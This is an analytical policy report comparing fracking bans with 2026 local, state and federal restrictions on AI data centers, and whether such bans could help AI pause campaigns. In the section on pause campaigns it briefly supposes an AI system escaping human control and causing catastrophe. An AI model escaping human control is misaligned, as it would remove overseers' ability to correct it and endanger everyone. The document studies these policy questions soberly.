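People who live near gas wells may differ from people who don't, in income or smoking for example. To account for this, the researchers compared babies born near a site with those born farther away, before and after fracking began there. They also compared siblings whose mother lived near an active site during only one of the pregnancies, which removes the effect of anything about the mother that stayed the same between them.

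Babies whose mothers lived within about half a mile of a fracking site were 25% more likely to have a low birth weight, according to UChicago News' *Hydraulic fracturing decreases infant health, study finds*. That increase would raise a rate of 8 in 100 babies to 10 in 100. The effect weakened with distance, and the researchers found none beyond about two miles. Low birth weight raises the risk of infant death, asthma and poor results at school.

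The study can't show what caused the harm, because air pollution, water pollution, noise and stress would all be greater near a well. Later work gives some support to water pollution as a cause. Hill and Ma, in a study that Aker and colleagues reviewed, looked at 325,439 births within 10 kilometers of drilling in Pennsylvania and counted the wells drilled near each community's water source during the pregnancy. More wells were associated with lower birth weights and more premature births. This finding matters for the house-price studies because they treat people on public water as fairly safe.

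Researchers disagree on which birth outcomes are affected. Casey and colleagues followed 10,496 mothers and babies in Pennsylvania and found more premature births near wells but no effect on birth weight. Their sample was about a hundredth the size of Currie's, so they could easily have missed a change in weight, and the two results are compatible.

New York's ban very probably spared some babies this harm, since companies would have drilled the same shale in similar countryside. Nobody can say how many without knowing where the wells would have gone, but the number would be small relative to the state's population because few people live within half a mile of a rural well pad. To the extent that the gas came from elsewhere instead, some families in Pennsylvania or Texas ended up near wells that would otherwise have been in New York.

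Currie said the gains in house prices could shrink as home buyers learned about the health risks. The $25,500 that New York homeowners apparently lost in 2008 reflects what buyers knew nine years before her study came out.

### Did the bans slow the industry elsewhere?

Supporters can argue that counting only the wells never drilled in New York understates the bans' effect. The bans might also have encouraged other states to tighten their rules, frightened investors, or strengthened campaigns against pipelines. The growth of American output does not disprove this, because output might have grown even faster without the bans, but it does limit how large the effect could have been.

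Colorado is the state where local bans most clearly contributed to stricter state rules, and those rules have not visibly held back production. The state's shale gas output rose by 14% between 2022 and 2024, according to the EIA, after it had adopted its 2020 rule on the distance between wells and homes. The rules may have moved wells away from houses, as intended, without reducing the amount of gas produced.

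Investors seem to have paid far more attention to gas prices than to the bans, since drilling did not stay weak when prices recovered. Output from shale and similar rock fell by about 1% in the first nine months of 2024, when gas was cheap. When prices rose the following year, total output reached a record 118.5 billion cubic feet a day. The increase was larger than New York's entire gas consumption. EIA's *United States on track for record natural gas production in 2026* (2026) forecasts another record, of 122.5 billion.

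The argument that blocking pipelines limits production is stronger. According to EIA, growth in Appalachian gas output has slowed in recent years because the region lacks pipelines to carry its gas to customers. Output grew by only 46 million cubic feet a day in 2024. The Mountain Valley Pipeline opened that June, and in 2025, with prices also higher, output grew by 1.1 billion cubic feet a day. That is about 400 billion cubic feet a year, more than New York would produce annually if its 9 trillion cubic feet lasted 30 years. Blocking a large pipeline can therefore hold back more gas than banning wells in a state with modest reserves.

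New York also used that power in 2016, when it refused a water permit for the Constitution pipeline, which would have carried Pennsylvania gas into the state. The developers shelved the project in 2020, but the dispute over new pipelines has continued. *New Poll Shows New Yorkers are Concerned about Energy Bills* (2025), from Natural Allies for Clean Energy Future, a group that promotes gas, reports that 59% of the state's voters opposed blocking pipelines from Pennsylvania.

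The evidence is too weak to credit the fracking ban with those pipeline refusals. Many of the same people campaigned against fracking and the pipelines, and the ban may have given them confidence and contacts. But a state can refuse a pipeline without banning fracking, and the EIA doesn't connect Appalachia's pipeline shortage with the bans. A fair test would compare pipeline decisions in states with and without strong anti-fracking movements.

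Even if no new pipelines were built in Appalachia, gas production could still grow in other basins. Drillers in the Permian added 2.7 billion cubic feet a day in 2025, more than twice Appalachia's increase and about half the national increase. The Haynesville shale in Louisiana and Texas is deeper and more expensive to drill, but companies went there too because it is close to LNG export terminals.

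## How do the 2026 votes against AI data centers compare with the fracking bans?

In 2026, American opponents of AI data centers won restrictions much faster than opponents of fracking had. New York's governor paused large projects in July, and Texas's governor did the same in August. On 3 November, voters in ten states sided against data centers on 40 of 41 local measures. But many of these restrictions are weaker than the fracking bans. Some are temporary or advisory, others only limit size, and Texas resumed issuing environmental permits less than two weeks after the election.

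### New York's one-year pause

On 14 July New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a halt of up to a year to permits for new data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more. It was the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Officials are supposed to use the time to write rules that protect electricity customers, the grid and the environment (Jackson and Bernard, *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Bisnow reported that the order halted $10 billion of development (*N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development*, 2026).

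Hochul's order resembles the one David Paterson issued on fracking in 2010. Paterson acted after the legislature had passed its own moratorium, and Hughes (2026) reported in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that Hochul did too. Both governors tied the halt to a study. But Paterson's order ran until state officials finished the study, which took another four and a half years. Hochul's has a one-year limit, so finding gaps in a draft of the study wouldn't be enough to prolong it. Data center opponents would have to persuade her to issue a new order.

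The pause covers only "discretionary" permits, which officials have some freedom to refuse. Earthjustice (2026), which is also defending New York's fracking ban in court, welcomed the order but warned against leaving gaps that developers could use. It urged Hochul to sign a separate bill, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. If signed, the bill would be a statute, like the state's 2020 fracking law, and a later governor could not undo it alone.

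### What voters decided in November

Other states hesitated to follow New York, but many cities and counties went ahead. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by early August, at least one local government in most states had moved to pause data center construction. Most of these governments wanted time to write standards, not a permanent ban.

The November measures were more varied. The table gives examples from Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

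| Kind of measure | Where | Effect of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana, Ohio | No data centers |
| Size limit | Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | No data centers using more than 25 megawatts |
| Voter approval | One community in Wisconsin | Developments costing over $450 million need a public vote |
| Refusal of a site | One community in Nevada | No data centers in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area |
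| Advisory question | One community in New Jersey, some in Illinois | No legal effect |

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven. One community each in California and Florida also voted for bans. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments, including data centers.

The size limits matter because a 25-megawatt cap allows an ordinary data center but not the largest AI projects. SpaceX plans one such project in South Texas with its own gas-fired power plant of about 750 megawatts, thirty times the cap (Mesa, 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*).

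The count of 40 out of 41, which Mesa takes from the election site Ballotpedia, is a good guide to opinion in those places, but it doesn't reliably show how many bans passed. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a tracker of the same votes, labels every measure "restrict" or "allow," whether it is a ban or an advisory question. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, overstates the results by writing that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted all planned facilities.

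Mahoney also reports that 77% of voters overall voted against data centers, while Denton's fracking ban won 59%. But citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, so many of the votes took place where opponents had already organized. The 77% therefore doesn't show how the whole country would vote.

### Power bills, water, noise and AI itself

Polls show similar but less dramatic opposition. In March, a Gallup survey found that seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction. Opposition to fracking in New York never polled this high before the state announced its ban.

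Opinion also changed quickly. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, reported in September that a year earlier most people had no view on them and the rest were evenly split.

The most common complaint is about electricity bills. Jamil Davis, who organizes voters in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he asked people about their problems. Voters also worry about water, the noise of cooling systems and generators, the land the buildings take up, and air pollution from new gas generators. Many add that a finished data center employs few people. Hochul gave much the same reasons for her order, saying that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

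It is harder to tell how many people object to AI itself. An NBC exit poll in November found that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two subjects, and the answers don't show which side a voter was on. *Is AI the new fracking?*, a Financial Times column (Foroohar, 2026), lists job losses from technology, power prices and water among the reasons projects ran into trouble. It also cites Pew surveys in which Americans were more negative about AI than people in any other country polled.

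Dislike of AI probably adds to the opposition, but the official reasons for the restrictions are almost all local. A company that paid for its own power, recycled its water and kept the noise down would address most of them without changing the AI models in its data center.

### San Marcos and Denton

San Marcos, a city between Austin and San Antonio, became the first in Texas to ban data centers. On 16 June its council voted 4 to 3 to define them in its zoning code and not allow them anywhere in the city, according to Ma (2026), in *San Marcos ban data centers, testing its local control*. Nobody had proposed one inside the city, but companies had proposed at least two in the surrounding parts of Hays County. Council members feared such projects would take water and power from residents.

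The city is relying on home rule, which 352 Texas cities have and counties do not. Hays County commissioners could only pass a nonbinding resolution. Hill County adopted a moratorium but withdrew it in early June after a developer sued for $100 million. Hood County dropped its own attempt when Paul Bettencourt, the Republican who leads the state Senate's committee on local government, asked the attorney general whether counties had the power to impose a moratorium.

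Bettencourt told the Texas Tribune that he would challenge San Marcos too. He cited a 2025 law that restricts indefinite moratoriums on some kinds of development, and a 2023 law, which critics call the "Death Star" law, that stops cities from contradicting state law. It is unclear whether he has challenged the city yet.

San Marcos is in a stronger legal position than Denton was. Denton's voters banned fracking in a city that already had gas wells, and the owners of the gas could not move it elsewhere. San Marcos excluded data centers before anyone had applied to build one. Landowners there can still build houses or shops, which makes it difficult to argue that the ban is a taking of property. House Bill 40, the law that ended Denton's ban, covers only oil and gas.

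The two laws Bettencourt named may not fit the case well either. A zoning code that permanently excludes a use is arguably not a moratorium, although a judge might decide that legislators who disliked indefinite pauses would have disliked a permanent ban even more. A challenger using the 2023 law would have to identify a state law that the ban contradicts. The New York towns of Dryden and Middlefield are a closer match for San Marcos than Denton is, because they also used zoning to keep out an industry before it arrived. Their bans survived, but under New York law rather than Texas law.

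The San Marcos ban looks politically fragile, since it would fall if one council member changed sides. In October, San Antonio chose a milder rule that requires its council to approve each new data center (Sundeen, 2026, *San Antonio leaders will now have to OK every new data center*). That rule would be harder to attack as a ban, but it also lets a future council approve every proposal.

### The Texas pause

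In 2015 Greg Abbott signed House Bill 40 and a law exempting large data centers from sales tax for 20 years. In November 2025, at an event with Google executives, he still called Texas the "epicenter of AI development." He changed his position in the summer of 2026, as he ran for re-election and rural communities fought new projects.

*Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Abbott told regulators in June to make data centers pay the full cost of the electrical equipment they need. At the end of the month he called for a ban on data centers in rural neighborhoods. On 3 August he ordered ERCOT, the nonprofit that runs the state's electric grid, to audit every data center seeking a connection and paused new connections in the meantime. On 21 September he extended the pause to environmental permits.

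About 300 large projects faced possible delays, but many others fell outside the August order, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). In October, two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, noticed that the environmental agency's automated system was still approving construction permits despite the September order. The agency suspended 17 approvals, shut the system down and made companies apply on paper.

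Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent, called the pause a "scam" and predicted that he would lift it the day after the election. She beat him on 3 November. Ten days later Abbott's office told the agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on how data centers affect nearby communities, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. One of the first was an air permit for the gas plant at SpaceX's project. *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that ERCOT had not yet published its findings and was aiming for 10 December. It is unclear whether the pause on grid connections has also ended.

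The permit pause lasted eight weeks. It had the same weakness as England's fracking moratorium, because the official who imposed it could end it alone. But it went further than anything fracking's opponents achieved in Texas, where no governor ever stopped drilling permits.

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January and has promised a new moratorium until legislators pass permanent rules. She wants developers to prove that households won't pay more for power or water, and she wants to end their subsidies and give communities a say over where data centers are built. She can replace Abbott's orders herself, but most bills passed this spring would not take effect until September 2027. She told CNN that she doesn't hate data centers, only the way they take advantage of Texas, so she seems to expect to allow them on stricter terms.

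### Will states cancel the local bans?

Some state legislatures overrode local fracking bans because most of their members favored drilling. State politicians now often compete to restrict data centers. Reason's article reports that governors who once welcomed these projects have begun issuing orders against them, and concludes that developers can't expect state governments to override local bans.

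In 2015, 24 Texas state senators voted to take away cities' power over drilling. In 2026, 23 state senators are backing a bill to repeal data centers' tax exemption, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee. Still, *Austin-area residents are pushing for data center bans* (Hunt and McAfee, 2026) reported in August that state leaders were divided and that attempts to regulate the industry had made little progress. Legislators who can't agree on statewide limits may leave cities free to set their own, but cities would be more secure with the legislators' support.

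Existing law also protects data center developers less than it protected drillers. The courts that ruled against cities in Colorado and Ohio relied on state laws written for oil and gas, which don't cover data centers. A developer could still argue that a city has misused its zoning power or broken a general state law, as Bettencourt does, but those arguments are weaker than one based on a statute written for the industry.

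Preemption could become more attractive with time. Aton notes that different rules in hundreds of places add delay and expense and are hard to lobby against one by one. Oil and gas companies responded to the same problem by hiring more lobbyists in state capitals. Technology companies can afford to do this too, but they would be asking legislators to override bans that many of their own voters support.

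### Could Congress override them instead?

President Trump still strongly supports data centers. On 31 August he wrote that communities rejecting them would "end up being backwards and poor." Federal officials also see data centers as a matter of national security because they want the United States to stay ahead in AI.

Reason's article cites a precedent, the Telecommunications Act of 1996. That law lets local governments zone phone towers, but they may not ban wireless service outright, must decide on applications within a reasonable time, and can't refuse a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal standards. A similar law for data centers would let a town decide where they go but not ban them everywhere, and it would probably cancel the bans in San Marcos and Piqua.

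Congress never overrode local fracking bans, and left them to the states. A federal override is therefore a bigger threat to data center bans than it was to fracking bans, but the threat is not immediate. In 2025 the Trump administration failed to get a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and in November Ohio elected Sherrod Brown to the Senate after he attacked his opponent as "the face of data centers." Phone towers also had an advantage over data centers in 1996, because people who disliked looking at a tower could still see why they would want a signal, while living near a data center doesn't get residents better service.

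### Who will defend a data center?

Foroohar's April column was among the first prominent comparisons of data centers with fracking. She argued that local opposition was slowing data centers as it had once slowed drilling. She advised technology companies to copy the oil industry's publicity campaigns, which had promised cheaper gas, good jobs and energy security. She cited an estimate by the research firm Strategas that American oil output would be a third of its present level if those campaigns had failed.

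That estimate gives advertising too much credit. Drilling grew fastest where private owners earned royalties and state governments wanted it. The industry also spent heavily on ballot campaigns with mixed results, defeating Proposition 112 in Colorado but losing badly in Denton. Besides publicity, Foroohar suggested that companies pay for grid upgrades and worker training, and eventually for a "data dividend" for the public.

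Tisha Schuller thinks better explanations won't work. She ran the Colorado Oil and Gas Association, the group that sued Longmont, during the fights over fracking. In *The Data Center Arc Isn't Fracking. It's Worse*, she says the important difference is loyalty. When Colorado drillers came under attack, she could call on families who had owned minerals for generations, and on car dealers and teachers with relatives in the business. They thought of themselves as living in oil and gas country. She has never met anyone who identifies as a "data center person," so she advises companies to build support by giving communities benefits they want.

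Schuller advises companies on this kind of opposition, and her article ends by inviting readers to contact her for a briefing, so she has a commercial reason to describe the fight as difficult but winnable. Still, her main point is consistent with independent evidence. Dokshin found that the New York towns closest to proposed gas wells rarely restricted fracking, probably because landowners there hoped for royalties. A data center developer, by contrast, buys or leases one site and pays the neighbors nothing.

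If Schuller is right, places that already have many data centers should be as willing to restrict them as places with none. There is some evidence of this. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline in DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Ohio and Illinois each have more than 200 in operation, and together they had 28 of the 41 ballot measures. By contrast, no state with a large shale industry banned fracking. But state totals don't show whether the towns that voted for bans already had data centers, and San Marcos had none. A town-by-town study like Dokshin's could settle the question.

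In August, Axios' *Data center backlash echoes fossil fuel politics* made a third comparison. Jane Kleeb, who helped lead the campaign against the Keystone XL oil pipeline and now works with opponents of data centers, told Axios that her earlier coalitions had taken years to build. Opposition to data centers has spread faster and more widely. Kevin Book, an energy analyst, still expected an outcome similar to that of the fracking protests. Most states responded to anger over fracking with stricter rules and sometimes higher taxes, and the industry kept operating.

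Book's account leaves out New York, Maryland and Vermont, but those states had no shale industry to shut down. His forecast also fits what officials have done so far. Hochul and most local governments paused projects so they could write rules, and Hinojosa's demands are mostly conditions for building. Schuller and Book can both be right, since an industry with few supporters may have to accept expensive conditions and still build a great deal.

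Opposition to data centers is bipartisan for now, as Schuller and Axios say, but it may not stay that way. Opposition to fracking in New York was also bipartisan at first, and fracking became a partisan issue within about three years. The same could happen with data centers, since Trump is defending them and Democrats are winning elections by attacking them. Republican legislatures might then become more willing to override local bans.

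### What opponents have stopped and what companies are building

The most widely quoted figure for blocked projects comes from Data Center Watch, a research project that counted $156 billion worth stopped or delayed by opponents in 2025, as Foroohar reported. The total includes delayed projects, some of which companies may still build. It also predates the pauses in New York and Texas and the November votes, so it excludes any projects those have stopped.

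Companies still planned to build far more than that. Foroohar put the expected spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and others on North American data centers in 2026 at around $700 billion. Dividing one figure by the other would be misleading, because they cover different years and companies spread the cost of a large project over several. But companies were still planning to spend this much after a year of blocked projects, so local opposition was probably not yet the main limit on construction in April.

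The opposition may still have had an effect that these totals don't show, since without it companies might have spent even more, or built sooner and in better locations. Foroohar noted that some data centers need to be near big cities to respond quickly, and that lenders were having trouble getting insurance for the largest projects.

New York's order halted $10 billion of development, less than half of the $24 billion that SpaceX's project in South Texas alone would cost. That project's power plant received its air permit soon after the Texas pause ended.

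## Could place-by-place bans slow the development of advanced AI?

A town can block a data center by refusing it a permit. AI pause campaigns want companies everywhere to stop developing models more capable than today's, which no town or state can order. Local bans could help the campaigns only indirectly, by leaving companies short of computing power or by prompting other governments to act.

### What pause campaigns want

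PauseAI began in 2023 and has groups in more than 15 countries. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI, write that the group publicly demands that everyone stop developing more advanced general-purpose AI for now, under a pause "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty." They fear that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before anyone knows how to control it, and that this could cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop companies from training the most capable systems anywhere in the world, and a permanent international body would enforce it. Data centers could still run existing models.

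PauseAI used to put more hope in one place going first. Its earlier proposal (PauseAI, 2024) said individual countries should pause immediately, especially the United States, or even just California, because nearly all the leading companies were there. The pause would have stopped the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and one of the proposed cutoffs was 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. Even then, the group did not expect any country to hold back for long unless others did too. Da Rui and Fournes now say PauseAI never asks for a unilateral pause. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own strategy, but American campaigners also generally accept that a pause must eventually be global.

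Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty in more detail. They think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge the political will doesn't exist. Members would have ways to act against countries that stay out, whereas New York had no comparable way to stop a well in Pennsylvania. According to the *Summary* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, if nothing else worked, carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence.

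Only one prominent proposal in Congress tries to slow AI by blocking construction. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centers nationwide. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity." The bill, *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes a 2023 open letter that asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also quotes a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence. But because the moratorium covers new construction, companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have.

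### Where the comparison with fracking breaks down

A town that keeps drillers out avoids the trucks, noise and spills, but it is still exposed to climate change, because methane from a well in another state warms the planet just as much. The catastrophic risks that pause campaigns fear resemble the climate harm. If an AI system escaped human control, people in a town without data centers would be no safer than anyone else.

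Even some of the ordinary harms of data centers cross local borders. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* points out that a new data center can raise bills for every customer of the same utility. Residents of a town that refuses a data center can therefore still face higher bills if it is built elsewhere in the utility's service area.

Computing is also much easier to move than gas. Drillers could not move the gas under Dryden to another town, so only someone with gas elsewhere could replace it. A data center developer who loses one site can take the same money, chips and plans to the next county. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that a developer who met opposition near Memphis moved the project across the state line into Mississippi. The institute supports moratoriums, so it had no reason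 to exaggerate this weakness.

Published estimates suggest that when a ban cuts gas production, producers elsewhere replace roughly two-thirds of the lost output. Nobody has measured the equivalent share for computing, but it could be close to 100% while most places still allow data centers, because one site is nearly as good as another. The share would fall as more places banned them.

Blocking some of a company's sites may also have little effect on its most advanced model. Suppose a company plans five large data centers and local opponents stop two of them. The company can train its next model at whichever of the other three opens first, so that model may not be delayed. It would have less computing power for experiments and customers, which could slow its later work. By contrast, every blocked gas well reduces output by the amount it would have produced.

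In both cases, people in a place with a ban can still buy the product from elsewhere. New Yorkers heat their homes with Pennsylvania gas, and people in San Marcos can use AI models that run in another state.

Companies and governments can also build abroad, and an American county has no influence over what China builds. Da Rui and Fournes accept that a pause fails if developers train their systems outside the treaty's reach, and they mention a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on a network of data centers. They don't think this makes a treaty hopeless. Leading Chinese scientists have signed warnings about catastrophic risk, and a Chinese safety framework from 2025 lists loss of control among the dangers.

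### Scarce power, delay and cost

A large AI data center needs a grid connection or its own power plant, which limits where developers can build. If enough of the suitable places refuse, companies will have to wait longer or pay more.

There are signs that this is starting to happen. At least nine states have elected new Democratic governors who campaigned on pausing or restricting data centers, according to *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026). *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links the midterm results to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares over the following days. The fall suggests that some investors expect local politics to affect the industry, though a fall that large also reflects other worries, such as whether AI spending will pay off.

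The most dramatic figure comes from *Trump's AI National Policy Framework*, an article by the activist news outlet Unicorn Riot, which reports that companies have delayed or cancelled nearly half of the American AI data centers planned for 2026. The article attributes this to both local restrictions and supply-chain problems. Equipment shortages would have held up many of these projects even if every town had welcomed them, so we can't tell from this figure how much the opponents achieved.

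Higher costs may not slow companies much either. By April 2026, 27 states were advancing bills that would make developers cover their energy costs and report their energy use, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Companies that can afford a project costing billions of dollars can probably afford its electrical equipment.

Threatening a ban could even speed up construction for a while. Kolhatkar's *The Fight Against Data Centers Is Bringing Americans Together*, an opinion article in favor of a moratorium, argues that companies are racing to build in as many places as possible before residents can stop them. The article gives no figures, but companies do have an incentive to build early, since most local bans don't apply to existing buildings.

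A delay helps a pause campaign only if someone uses the time. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that, to address local harms, officials need to spend a moratorium gathering data and making companies more open. For catastrophic risk, the equivalent would be safety research or progress on a treaty, and a county zoning board can't provide either.

Some critics also fear that limiting computing could lead to a sudden, dangerous jump in capabilities when the limit ended. Researchers would keep finding more efficient ways to train models while companies waited for new data centers, and developers could then combine the better methods with far more computing. Supporters of a pause answer that governments could let computing grow in small, scheduled steps. An international body might be able to coordinate such a schedule, but hundreds of towns acting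 separately could not.

PauseAI itself expects limits on computing to become less effective over time. In its 2024 proposal, it warned that training a potentially superintelligent model might eventually cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on ordinary consumer hardware. If that happened, refusing permits for enormous data centers would no longer stop anyone from training such a model.

### Imitation and pressure for national rules

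Local restrictions have spread. At least 17 of the local measures that passed in November were total bans, and several more places will vote by early 2027, according to Liu and colleagues. State bills have also become less likely to offer incentives for data centers. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) reports that the share of data center bills creating or increasing incentives fell from about 32% of 308 bills in earlier years to 11% of 473 recent ones.

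Bernard counted bills rather than laws, and many bills never pass. The comparison also can't show that one town's ban caused another's, because voters everywhere were reading about the same electricity costs. But local governments do learn from each other. In a February 2026 statement from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders said that people had called a data center moratorium "radical" and "fringe" when he proposed one, until Denver's mayor and other local officials announced their own.

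Local fights have also produced a national campaign. In June, more than 520 organizations, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, asked Congress to halt the approval and construction of new hyperscale data centers nationwide, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). These groups have organized nationally faster than fracking's opponents did, though fracking's opponents never persuaded Congress to restrict drilling nationally.

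Congress has offered them much less than they asked for. According to News From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026), the House overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to pay for the electricity they use, but would let them decide against it. Ten days later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called a measure on electricity costs "relatively toothless" and the only action Congress could plausibly take before the elections. Warnings about an existential threat to humanity seemed unlikely to change that.

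Data center opponents far outnumber the members of PauseAI, whose largest protest drew 300 people in London. The main problem with treating these opponents as allies of a pause is that politicians can satisfy most of them without slowing AI at all. A lawmaker who hears mostly about electricity bills, for example, will naturally respond with a law that addresses those.

In a related objection from the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centers a tempting shortcut and argues that the harder task is democratic control over how AI develops. That is a fair description of local bans, which decide where companies may put computers but not what they may do with them. Someone who wants democratic control could still support a ban as a bargaining tool, because a company has a reason to negotiate only while it still needs a permit.

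### Rules on what companies sell

A state can also set conditions on the AI systems that companies sell or use there, wherever the computers are. A developer can't avoid such a rule by moving a data center to Mississippi. It has to comply or stop serving customers in that state, which would be expensive if the state is large.

France banned fracking but not imports of fracked gas, so its ban put no pressure on drillers in Texas. Buyers would have struggled to identify fracked gas anyway, because pipelines mix supplies from many wells. An AI model comes from a known company, which makes a rule on sales easier to apply.

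Colorado shows the promise and the weakness of this approach. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that businesses and governments use for important decisions, such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued. Companies don't usually go to court over rules they can ignore, so xAI's suit suggests the law could have changed how it operated. But in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notifying people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed to the retreat, although legislators had amended the law before.

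Conditions on sales would not pause AI development, however, because a company could train a dangerous model, use it for its own research and never sell it in the state. To prevent that, a government needs authority over training.

### Has protest stopped other technologies?

Supporters of AI protests have looked for technologies that campaigners helped restrain despite strong commercial or military interests. They cite Germany's closure of its nuclear power plants, Europe's near-halt in approvals of genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, and cancelled experiments in reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. They also cite the arms-control treaties that followed the American nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, and the climate protests that pushed Britain toward earlier emissions targets, but their list does not include fracking.

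Skeptics reply that none of those industries could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments did not see any of their technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness. They think AI is more like the railroads. Supporters answer that nuclear weapons were extremely important to national security, and that German energy companies lost tens of billions of euros in expected profits when the government reversed its plan to keep reactors open longer.

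The supporters are right that campaigners can defeat powerful interests within a country, as they also did in New York and France. But the record is less encouraging for anyone who wants to stop a technology everywhere. European farmers grow about 100,000 hectares of genetically modified crops, while American farmers grow more than 70 million. Germany closed its reactors while France was investing in new ones. The gas industry kept growing outside the places with fracking bans.

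The cases that ended in international agreements are closer to what PauseAI wants. In the 1970s, American environmental groups helped win a national ban on some uses of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, years before countries agreed to phase those chemicals out. But the United States stood to gain from cutting them even if it acted alone, and the manufacturers had substitutes to sell. AI companies have no substitute for their most advanced models and believe they would fall behind if they stopped.

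Pause campaigns do have one advantage that opponents of fracking lacked. PauseAI's 2024 proposal points out that a few firms control the supply of advanced AI chips, so governments could track who gets them. Oil and gas companies could buy rigs, sand and pipe from many suppliers. The concentrated chip supply makes a treaty easier to enforce than a worldwide fracking ban would have been. But national governments control chip exports, so tracking chips does little to help a town.

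Da Rui and Fournes argue that even unsuccessful campaigns for a pause can make other safety rules possible. They say politicians act when they can see voters who care, and that a movement has to be organized before a crisis creates an opportunity. They describe a conversation with Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them but said she needed more public support. Their article is an appeal for donations, and one conversation is weak evidence. But New York's history partly supports the argument, because years of organizing put campaigners in a position to benefit from new research and a favorable court ruling.

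They don't plan to build that movement out of the data center protests. They want PauseAI to keep its distance from general anti-AI feeling, which they think could make the group look hostile to technology or link it with violence. They also note that parts of the industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centers as saboteurs or foreign plants. This caution protects the message about extinction, but it leaves PauseAI separate from the largest movement now obstructing AI companies.

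### Can Washington cancel state AI laws?

House Bill 40 overrode Denton's fracking ban quickly and decisively because it was a statute, passed by a legislature that clearly had power over the city. Federal attempts to override state AI laws have been slower and weaker.

In July 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state and local AI laws (AI Now Institute, *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation*). Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

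President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with AI laws that the administration considers "onerous." EPIC's director, Alan Butler, responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The order does not cancel any. The task force has to persuade judges to do that, while the funding threat gives states a reason to back down on their own.

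The administration made two more attempts in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The commission's argument resembles the one that defeated Longmont's fracking ban. But Longmont's ban obstructed detailed fracking rules from Colorado's oil and gas regulator, and Congress has passed no comparable rules for AI.

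Six months after Trump's order trying to block state AI regulations, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reported that by the end of November 2026 the main federal attempts were still an order, a framework and a proposed statement, none of which Congress had turned into a statute.

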